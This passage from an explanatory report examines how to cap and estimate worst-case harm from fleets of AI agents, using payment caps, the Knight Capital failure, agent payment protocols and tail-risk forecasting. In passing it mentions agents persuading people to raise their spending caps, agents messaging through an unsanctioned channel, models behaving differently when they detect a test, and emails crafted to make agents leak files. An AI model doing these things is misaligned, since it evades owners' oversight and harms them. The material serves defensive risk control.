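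The bank could also cap the fleet's total spending. If the agents normally spend $300,000 a day in total, a shared cap of $1 million leaves plenty of room and cuts the worst case to a fifth. Grid planners get a similar reduction by assuming that only some chargers switch together, but the bank would enforce its lower figure. However, 2,000 faulty agents could use up the whole $1 million and stop the other 8,000 from buying anything.

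### What the $5 million leaves out

The cap limits the money that leaves the accounts the bank monitors. An agent can cost its owner more than the cap in several ways.

| What an agent does | What the bank counts that day | What the owner may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a two-year contract at $400 a month | $400 | $9,600 |
| Promises a customer a $3,000 refund | $0 | $3,000 |
| Uses three cards, each with its own $500 cap | $500 per card | $1,500 a day |
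| Persuades someone to raise its cap to $5,000 | Up to $5,000 | $5,000 a day |
| Buys a scarce part at the same time as many other agents | The price paid | The price paid, plus higher prices on later orders |

Contracts and refunds create debts, which the bank sees only when someone pays them. If a cap then blocks the payment, the owner still owes the money and may also be in breach of contract.

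Extra cards multiply the limit. If every agent in the fleet had three cards, the limit would be $15 million a day. If the agents could open new accounts themselves, there would be no limit.

People may raise a cap even if the agent doesn't persuade them to. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, expects people to loosen permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to tighten them.

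### Half a million messages

The same calculation works for messages. If a mail server lets each of the 10,000 agents send 50 messages a day, the fleet can send at most 500,000 a day.

A cap on messages should count each recipient, so one message to a mailing list with 10,000 addresses counts as 10,000. Message size also matters, because a large attachment can carry a whole database. If the server allows attachments of 10 megabytes, 500,000 messages can carry five terabytes out of the company. Limiting messages to 1,000 characters with no attachments would reduce that to 500 million characters.

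Even a crude cap can slow down harm. If the law firm's assistant could send only 50 messages a day, with one file in each, it would need 40 days to leak all 2,000 client files, and someone might well notice before then.

A cap on the number of messages does not limit what those messages cause. A purchasing agent loses at most one dollar for each dollar it spends, but a message that orders lunch counts the same toward a message cap as one that cancels a patient's operation.

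A cap on email also doesn't limit messages sent by other means. For example, a meter on outgoing email would have counted none of the messages that OpenAI's agents left on their unsanctioned board during the Hugging Face breach.

### What US brokers must check before an order

Stock trading offers a tested precedent, because trading programs have long sent orders faster than people can review them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

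A later SEC enforcement order, SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), summarises the financial checks. A broker's systems must be reasonably designed to stop two kinds of order from entering the market:

- orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance, added up for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- erroneous orders, meaning those that break price or size limits, singly or over a short period, or that look like duplicates.

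Suppose a broker sets a customer's threshold at $10 million. The customer has already bought $9 million of shares and has another $800,000 of orders waiting. A new order for $500,000 would bring the total to $10.3 million, so the broker's system should refuse it. A system that ignored the waiting orders would calculate a total of $9.5 million and accept the new one.

The broker chooses the thresholds, and the controls must be "reasonably designed", which is weaker than a guarantee. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

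### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million when its order-routing program, SMARS, malfunctioned. While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

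SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old function in the program had once used a running count of the shares bought to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 and moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On the eighth server, customers' orders therefore started the old function, which kept sending orders with no count to stop it.

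Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS, the program that was trading. The SEC found that most of the firm's other controls were also not connected to SMARS.

| Control | What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Capital threshold for the whole firm | No threshold linked to order entry | Nothing refused an order |
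| Limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | $2 million | No automatic control enforced it |
| Position limits | Limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders still waiting |
| Price limit | 9.5% away from the best quoted price | It did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | None | Nobody had built one |
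| Monitoring screen | A display of positions after each trade | It raised no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have let nearly all of them through, and Knight needed a cap on the running total. The two unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that held them. At that morning's average pace, enforcing that limit would have stopped the trading within about a second.

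Knight also had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but these could not catch a fault inside SMARS. The SEC criticized the firm for having no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. Similarly, a cap inside an AI agent's own software will not catch a fault in software that runs after the cap.

Human monitoring also failed. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which started the old function on those too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

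Knight's trades also harmed other investors. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Even a perfect cap on a firm's own losses would not account for these effects.

The rule was already in force, and Knight had concluded that it complied. In its assessment, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS went wrong. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one desk mistakenly kept using test data to generate quotes. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly.

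Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Regulators have since added guidance and duties that mainly concern the people and procedures around the caps. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the staff's reading of the rule, though that reading does not bind the Commission. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued guidance in 2015 on supervising trading algorithms. A 2016 rule required people who design or significantly modify trading strategies to register. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's annual certification. These measures should make a failure like Knight's less likely, but a broker's maximum loss still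 depends on the threshold it picks and on whether its software enforces it.

### How payment systems limit agents' purchases

Payment companies have begun to build similar checks for AI agents. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available and to spend no more than $1,000.

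The user first approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, which produces a signed record called an open mandate. When the agent finds tickets, it creates a second, closed mandate for that exact purchase. The payment credentials provider checks the purchase against the limits before releasing the credentials, and the seller separately checks the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, and treats the agent as a potential attacker.

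AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including approved sellers, a range for each payment, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. In its examples, the maximum payment is $100.50 and the agent may pay once a month, up to 12 times, which would allow $1,206 in total. The example budget lowers that to $1,000, but to enforce it the checker must track past spending. For each request, it adds the amount to everything already spent under that mandate and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. After payments of $400 and $350, a request for $250 would pass and one for $300 would fail.

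The spending tally covers one mandate, so a user who signs three mandates of $1,000 has authorised $3,000. If a mandate has no budget, AP2 forbids the agent to present it again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, even though AP2 does not trust the agent. A credential provider could fix this by keeping its own record of the mandates it has already honoured.

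The specification gives the range for each payment in cents, and one of its examples writes $200 as 20000. Another example writes the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who followed the second example could read a limit of 20000 as $20,000 instead of $200.

Visa released a pilot of its own system in September 2025, according to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025). Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* lists the details an agent must send before it can buy anything, including a "decline threshold" in a stated currency and an expiry time. Visa then issues payment credentials for a specific amount and seller. It checks the agent's request against the instruction the user approved, and the seller's charge against the agent's request.

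An agent can later ask Visa to change the instruction, and the details in that request include the decline threshold. The request must also include evidence of how and when someone verified the customer. The cap stays outside the agent's control if that evidence always reflects a fresh approval, but it would limit very little if an agent could resend an old approval with a higher threshold.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, lets a user sign limits that last from 24 hours to 30 days. In one example, the user requests a tennis racket and balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the price and the shop, but the specification treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. The user might therefore get the wrong racket, but could not lose more than $300.

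Dakota, a provider of payments in digital dollars, says in its documentation that customers most commonly authorise more than they meant to by confusing a shared cap with a cap for each supplier. If an agent may pay three suppliers, a shared budget of $10,000 a month limits the total to $10,000, but a cap of $10,000 for each supplier allows $30,000. Dakota therefore refuses to add a supplier to an existing mandate unless the mandate also has a cap on the total. It also counts its customers' fees towards the cap, so a payment of $100 with a $10 fee uses up $110.

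These designs are sensible and address several of the faults in Knight's controls. But specifications and product pages only describe how limits are supposed to work, and Knight's controls had faults even though the firm had a written description of them.

### Three conditions for a valid cap

A cap gives a true worst case only under three conditions.

1. **A meter.** Something counts the quantity that matters, in a unit that adds up, and includes fees and requests still waiting.
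2. **A gate that every action passes.** The gate refuses an action before it takes effect, and the agent can neither go around the gate nor raise the limit.
3. **A tally across accounts.** One total covers every card, login and copy of the agent.

As with forbidden pairs of actions, the gate must handle requests one at a time. If an agent has spent $400 of its $500 cap and sends two $100 requests at the same instant, a gate that checks both requests before recording either one will let the agent spend $600.

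Few of the things that agents do meet all three conditions.

| Activity | Meter | Gate | Tally | What a cap limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Dollars | Card network or credential provider | Yes, within one provider | Money paid out |
| Share orders | Dollars or shares | The broker | Yes, for each customer | The position, but not the loss on borrowed shares |
| Paid computing | Dollars or hours | The provider, if it refuses requests over the limit | Yes, within one provider | The bill |
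| Email | Messages, recipients or characters | The mail server, if there is no other way out | Yes, within one company | Volume, but not consequences |
| Deleting records | Records | The database, if the agent has no other login | Yes, within one database | Records lost |
| Signing contracts | Value, if someone reads the terms | A person who must sign | Seldom | Nothing, unless a person signs |
| Running commands on a computer | None for the effects | Only partial | None | Running time, but not effects |
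| Advising a user | None | None | None | Nothing |

Money meets the conditions best because banks already count it and an agent needs someone else's cooperation to send a payment. An agent can run a command on its own computer without anyone's approval, unless the operator has added a check.

Researchers have tried to fill the gaps in that table with a single measure for every kind of harm. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world with an AI system switched on to the world without it, and penalising the system for the difference. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing, so it penalises breaking a vase more than moving it. In 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for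 changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. These methods reduced side effects in small simulated worlds, and a 2020 follow-up worked in a larger game, but they do not seem to have become limits on any commercial agent. All of them require predicting what would have happened without the agent, which is hard when the agent sends email to strangers. The penalty is also part of the agent's own training or planning, so it influences the agent's choices without capping what it can do.

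## Estimating losses that have no known maximum

An operator can cap what an agent spends but has no way to meter the harm from its bad advice or persuasive emails. The operator can still estimate how often the agent will cause harm and how much that harm will cost. Banks make similar estimates for loans, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts their method to AI agents.

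Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Its numbers illustrate the argument and do not describe any real system.

### A loan formula for agents

A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the bank would lose, times the amount owed. A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 45% loss has an expected loss of $900. The version for agents is

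expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the probability that a run of *T* steps includes at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the share that someone can repair. That share is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it.

Suppose *h* is 0.00001 and an agent takes 500 steps before anyone checks its work. The probability of harm is about 0.5% per run, or about 50 harmful runs in 10,000. Suppose also that a harmful action corrupts all 2,000 files the agent can reach, at $100 a file. If staff notice in time in 80% of cases and can restore the files in half of those, they avoid 40% of the damage, which reduces the severity to $60 a file. The expected harm is then about $600 per run, or $6 million for 10,000 runs.

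In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the probability of harm grows slightly less than linearly with the number of steps when *h* is small, although they describe the growth as "super-linear". Doubling the run to 1,000 steps raises the probability from 0.499% to 0.995%, slightly less than double, because a run with two harmful actions counts only once. Real agents could become riskier with every step, for example if they gather passwords as they go, but the formula cannot represent that because it uses the same *h* throughout.

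### Fifty failures or ten thousand

The average number of harmful runs is a poor guide to the risk in a fleet whose agents share a fault. If the 10,000 runs fail independently, the number of harmful runs will usually be within about 14 of the average of 50. If one flaw in a shared model makes them all fail together, there is a 99.5% chance that no runs are harmful and a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 are.

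| Harmful runs out of 10,000 | Runs fail independently | Runs fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 50 |
| 99th percentile | About 67 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | About 70 | About 5,000 |
| Maximum | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The 99th percentile excludes the synchronised fleet's disaster, which has a probability of 0.5%, but the average of the worst 1% includes it. At $120,000 of harm per failed run, that disaster would cost $1.2 billion.

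Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents averages out their separate faults but not a fault they share. In their simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover losses up to the 99th percentile. The reserve fell to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when the agents shared a model.

Harm also grows when agents copy one another. If each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm its peers cause, the fleet's average harm in the model grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is one half.

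Multiplying three averages can also understate the expected harm, because one attack can worsen all three factors at once. Another simulation covered 500,000 runs, 3% of them under attack. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share of the loss from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the agent's reach by 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave an expected harm of $838 per run, but the true average was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of runs, 98% were under attack.

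### What a clean test proves

The formula is only as good as *h*, which someone has to measure. If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, the tester can find the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 600 clean runs, this limit is 0.5%, which still allows 50 harmful runs in 10,000. Reducing it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

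Fleets soon become too large for such tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the test. Because a model's answers vary, a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability.

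The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
3. Extend the line to find the highest score to expect among many more requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The simplified example below uses invented figures and two points instead of ten. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the others come from extending the line.

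| Rarity of the request | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% were.

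The method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though the probabilities were small enough that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Although this is an improvement, an operator cannot use the forecasts as upper limits when a third of them are too low.

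Jones and colleagues also tested actions that agents might take. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different assistants and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that answers to such questions may not match behaviour in open-ended work.

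Their forecasts reached at most a thousand times beyond the test. The forecasts cover only how likely a behaviour is, not how much damage it does, so the operator still needs the other two factors in the harm formula.

### Cheaper ways to find rare failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it would answer harmfully if asked many times. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked each one once, and 74% harmfully at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

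Ten thousand attempts per request take a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers common, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the altered model would include about 250 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would most likely include none.

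This approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could measure probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a method that works without that access and identifies the kinds of prompt most likely to cause severe behaviour.

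Much smaller probabilities also matter for large fleets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too small to estimate by ordinary sampling, and offers a way to score estimates of them. The *h* in the example above, one harmful step in 100,000, is at the upper end of that range.

### Attackers, updates and models that notice a test

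Like all estimates from random testing, these hold only if the inputs in use resemble those in testing, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one email in a million would make an agent leak its owner's files. If 10,000 agents each receive 100 ordinary emails a day, about one leak a day will happen by chance. An attacker who finds an email that causes a leak can send it to all 10,000 agents in one morning.

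Angell and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, harmless rephrasing of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also found that estimates from a set of test requests could predict the average and worst risk on new requests, so rewording does not by itself rule out forecasting.

Nagaraj and Lee try to account for attackers by replacing the probability of an attack with its cost. Their worst case is the attack with the greatest expected harm minus the attacker's cost. An attack that does $300,000 of harm and costs $20,000 to mount would rank above one that does $1 million of harm and costs $900,000. This approach is sensible, but nobody has measured the costs. Nagaraj and Lee call the calibration of their numbers the central unsolved problem, because a competent attacker tries to make past frequencies irrelevant.

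Updates cause a similar problem. Thirty thousand clean runs support a failure rate below one in 10,000 for the version tested, but are weak evidence about the next one. Nagaraj and Lee would repeat the validation whenever the supplier updates the model or the operator changes its instructions or tools.

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from one comparison because of this concern. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a test record with no failures is compatible with any failure rate in real use, and more test runs of the same kind won't help.

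Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of requests. They suggest applying their forecast continuously to real traffic, which would reduce the mismatch between testing and use but would also mean learning about some of the risk after release.

### Why no reserve works like bank capital

A bank covers its expected losses with interest and provisions. It also holds capital for losses above that level, up to the 99.9th percentile set by international rules. Capital works because a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss on any loan. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do this for AI agents, for three reasons.

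One faulty run might leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation, and these harms have no common unit. Nagaraj and Lee think there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar, and that choosing one hides a value judgement. That seems right about the harm itself, but courts and regulators put prices on such harm when they set compensation and fines, so a company can set aside money for what it may owe. That amount may still understate the harm to the people whose records leaked.

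The protections also only partly substitute for one another. A company can't use spare reviewers to restore deleted files, whereas a bank can use the same dollar for any loss. But in Nagaraj and Lee's model, both review and the ability to undo actions reduce recoverable financial losses, so a company could trade some of one for the other. Extra protection becomes less effective as a company adds more. In one simulation, the first unit of review cut the 99th-percentile loss by $4,056 and the last by $589.

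Their strongest reason is that some harm is irreversible. Money held in reserve cannot make a leaked medical file private again. They also give the example of a payment that nobody can claw back, which is weaker because a company that loses $80,000 this way can replace it from a reserve, as a bank does when a borrower defaults. The argument holds for harm that money cannot repair, but not for every irreversible action.

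Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single reserve figure with the set of all combinations of protections that keep each kind of harm within its own limit. An operator then picks the cheapest combination. In their example, that combination blocks 99% of catastrophic actions, even though blocking costs four times as much per unit as review.

### Whether approval is review or prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, some limits cannot be met without prevention, meaning controls that make an action impossible. Suppose an operator wants the average loss in the worst 1% of runs to be at most $2,500. In their example, 0.59% of runs include a catastrophe that costs at least $50,000. Those runs make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500. If review and recovery cannot affect catastrophes, no amount of either will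 meet the limit.

The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, which is true of a reviewer who reads the logs the next day but not of one who must approve a payment before it goes out. Nagaraj and Lee are inconsistent about what review can do. In their first simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, including catastrophic ones. In the model behind the proof, review has no effect on catastrophes. In their advice to companies, they count sending an irreversible action through a separate path with its own authorisation as prevention.

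An approval step counts as prevention if the action cannot happen without approval, and as review if it can. If an agent can only draft payments, and a person must release them from a system the agent cannot use, the agent lacks permission to pay, so the step prevents it from paying on its own. If a reviewer checks some payments while the rest go through, the step is review.

Approvers also make mistakes, especially if they rely on the agent's own description of what they are approving. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review blocks a catastrophe with probability *q*, the minimum loss in their proof is multiplied by 1 − *q*, and prevention becomes partly replaceable. Their simulated catastrophes were often larger than $50,000, and the average loss in the worst 1% of runs was about $148,000. An approver would have to catch about 98.3% of the catastrophes to bring that average down to $2,500.

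Even a small miss rate leads to many catastrophes over enough runs. In the first simulation, review alone left a catastrophe in about 6.6 of every 10,000 runs, or about 660 a year for a company with a million runs a year. Removing the permission would leave none, provided the software that enforces the removal works.

So the result depends on how a company arranges its controls, as Nagaraj and Lee accept. However the controls are arranged, one that acts after an irreversible action cannot reduce its harm. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters in practice, because a company that spends its whole safety budget on monitoring and alerts does nothing about this kind of loss.

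### When the estimated worst case is infinite

Nagaraj and Lee also allow for the possibility that the estimated probabilities are wrong. They look for the alternative set of probabilities with the highest average loss, after subtracting a penalty that grows as the alternative moves away from the original estimate. If *L* is the total loss and δ is the planner's degree of caution, the result is

(1/δ) × log E[exp(δL)],

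where E is the average under the original estimate. A larger δ means a smaller penalty, so the planner takes more extreme alternatives seriously.

Suppose one harmful event is likely in the period, with an average size of $1 million, and the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. With δ measured per million dollars, the result in millions is 1/(1 − δ):

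| Caution, δ | Result with no limit on event size | Result if prevention limits each event to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 million | Just under $2 million |
| 0.9 | $10 million | About $6.3 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $10 million |

The result is infinite when the average of exp(δL) is infinite. Moving a little probability onto a huge loss then raises the average loss by more than it raises the penalty, no matter how large the loss is. This can happen at any level of caution with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are more common than in an exponential distribution. In a heavy-tailed example, Nagaraj and Lee's estimates did not converge as the sample grew, with successive values of 13.9, 66.9, 38.0 and 89.9.

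Prevention makes the result finite by cutting off the largest harms. Nagaraj and Lee say the problem is finite only with prevention, which is true for heavy-tailed harm. But for exponential harm, a planner with modest caution gets a finite answer without a cut-off, as the first column of results shows.

In the bottom row, the cut-off, or limit on each event, determines the whole estimate, so a limit of $100 million would have given an estimate of $100 million. A payment cap can supply this limit for money, but no one knows the limit for open-ended actions such as an email assistant's messages, so the operator would have to guess the number that the estimate depends on most.

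### A price for every action

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes pricing an agent's actions before it takes them. The price applies only to actions with effects outside the agent, such as payments, emails and database changes.

The price, or toll, of an action is its risk minus the risk of a safe default that the contract fixes in advance. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. Suppose an agent is about to pay a $2,000 invoice that has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the expected loss is $20. If the person approving the payment would miss the fraud one time in ten, the expected loss from the default is $2 and the toll is $18. Chen's preferred measure of risk gives extra weight to large losses, but the subtraction works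 the same way.

A gate outside the agent then enforces a budget. It uses a cautious upper estimate of each toll, because calculating the exact toll would take too long. With a budget of $50 and an upper estimate of $20 for each invoice, the agent can pay two. The gate blocks the third, replaces it with the default or refers it to a person. Chen proves that if the upper estimates are all valid with 95% confidence, then with the same confidence, the true tolls of the allowed actions add up to no more than $50.

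The budget limits the total risk the agent takes on, not the losses that follow. If one of the two invoices is fraudulent, the owner loses $2,000. Chen describes the result as a guarantee about reserve accounting and does not claim that it improves outcomes.

The scheme also prevents an agent from lowering the toll by splitting a payment within one account, because the toll depends on the account's running total of exposure. If the toll on a total of *E* dollars is *E*²/10,000, one payment of $1,000 costs $100. Ten payments of $100 cost $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, for the same total of $100. But if the agent could start a new account for every payment, each would cost $1 and the total would be only $10. Chen acknowledges this gap and relies on the contract to combine related accounts and sessions.

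Chen proves that the toll on an irreversible action is above zero whenever the action could add a loss that nothing later can repair and the risk measure registers that loss. The total reserve rises only if the new action is riskier than the worst one the agent could already take. For example, if an agent can already transfer $1 million, letting it also delete a $10,000 database would raise the toll on some actions but not the total reserve.

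The scheme depends on several conditions:

- Someone can define the loss from the action and the loss from its default.
- The gate can observe the agent's total exposure and update it before pricing the next action.
- The upper estimates are valid for all the actions that the gate prices, taken together.
- For the result about irreversible actions, the worst-case risks are finite.

The condition on upper estimates is the hardest to meet. Standard methods for producing these estimates assume that future cases resemble past ones. Here, the estimates influence what the agent does next, so the cases change. Chen notes that this generally breaks the assumption and that more adaptive methods are needed.

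Invoices nearly meet all four conditions, because the amount is known and a fraudulent invoice can't cost more than its face value. An email to a stranger meets almost none of them, because the loss it causes depends on what the stranger does.

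## Chosen scenarios and what insurers do with them

If an operator cannot cap the harm from an agent's emails or estimate its probability, it can still choose some severe events and check whether the company would survive them. Grid operators, banks and insurers already plan this way for events whose risks they cannot fully calculate.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test starts with an event and measures how bad it would be. The planner chooses a scenario *s* and works out the loss *L(s)*. A reverse stress test starts with a loss *B* that the company could not survive, and the planner looks for every scenario with

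L(s) ≥ B.

British regulators made reverse stress tests compulsory for larger banks and insurers after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose the company with 10,000 purchasing agents has $8 million in cash. In a stress test, it might assume that a bug makes 1,000 agents spend up to their $500 caps for a day. That costs $500,000, which the company can afford. In a reverse stress test, it would look for ways to lose the whole $8 million. At $5 million a day, two days of unnoticed overspending would be enough, or a few minutes around midnight if the caps reset then. The company now knows that it needs lower caps or a way to stop the fleet within hours, without having had to work out which bug, thief or misleading web page might start the spending.

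This makes the reverse test a better fit for agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before approval. A broad agent's possible activities are "by construction, not enumerable", so assessors often refuse to approve one for real use.

Even if an owner cannot list what an agent might do, they can usually name what the business must not lose. For the law firm, that might be its confidential files, its case database together with the backups, and the money it holds for clients. The firm can trace the permission graph backwards from each of these to find the agents that could reach it.

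The reverse test finds only the routes that appear on the graph, so it would miss a payment that an agent talks an employee into making. It also uses the company's own survival as its threshold, which is a poor one for harm to other people. A firm could easily survive an agent that ruins a stranger, so outsiders' losses have to be listed separately.

### The events a grid has to survive

The contingencies that grid planners prepare for are chosen scenarios too, which Sygensys calls "a reasonable list of severe events".

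EU rules from 2017 set the reference incident for the grid that covers most of continental Europe at 3,000 MW in either direction, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The grid's operators together hold enough fast reserve to cover it. The British security standard requires the British grid to withstand a single loss of supply of up to 1,800 MW.

On 9 August 2019 the British grid operator held about 1,000 MW of automatic backup, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source running that afternoon. According to the operator's technical report, the losses came to 1,878 MW: 737 MW from an offshore wind farm, 641 MW in stages from a gas-fired power station, and about 500 MW from small generators. The reserve would have covered any one of these losses, but they all happened within about a minute and a half.

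In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, rising voltage led power stations to disconnect to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further. Spain's government said that 15 GW of generation was lost in five seconds, five times the reference incident for continental Europe. The European list measured events in megawatts, but extra reserve power does little against rising voltage.

A reverse stress test can improve the planner's list for chargers. A planner could work out how many 7 kW chargers would have to start at once to exceed 1,800 MW, instead of assuming that 2% of chargers switch together. It would take about 257,000, which is 2.1% of the low forecast for 2035 and 1% of the high one. The planner can then check whether any tariff, aggregator or car maker controls that many.

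### Entries with and without a size

Even an incomplete grid list has an advantage over a list for agents, because planners can compute the size of each entry.

| Event on the list | Size | What determines the size |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor at Hinkley Point C trips | 1.6 GW | Its rated output |
| A tariff change starts 500,000 chargers | 3.5 GW | The contract list and the chargers' labels |
| A bug makes 10,000 purchasing agents spend all they can | $5 million a day | The bank's caps |
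| An attacker takes over the law firm's assistant | 2,000 files | The access rules |
| A faulty update makes 10,000 advice agents give wrong drug doses | Unknown | What the users do with the advice |

Someone planning for AI agents can work out the size of an entry only where a cap or an access rule already limits it. For the drug doses, the planner could assume that one user in a thousand follows the wrong advice and is harmed, but nobody has measured that share.

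The drug scenario is still worth rehearsing, because the planner can at least count the people it would affect. If each agent answers 20 questions an hour, the fleet gives 200,000 answers an hour. A company that takes six hours to notice the fault would have 1.2 million answers to correct. The rehearsal would also show whether anyone on duty can switch off the fleet and whether the company has records of whom to contact.

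### How insurers add up losses from one cause

Insurers worry about accumulation, the total they would have to pay if one cause led many customers to claim. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, requires the syndicates that write its policies to estimate what each disaster on a fixed list would cost them. It calls these "realistic disaster scenarios", and a hurricane hitting Miami is one example.

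For each scenario, the insurer estimates the loss *xᵢ* of every affected customer. It subtracts the deductible *Dᵢ*, which the customer bears, and pays the rest up to the policy's limit *Kᵢ*. Its total payout is the sum over all affected customers of

min(Kᵢ, max(0, xᵢ − Dᵢ)).

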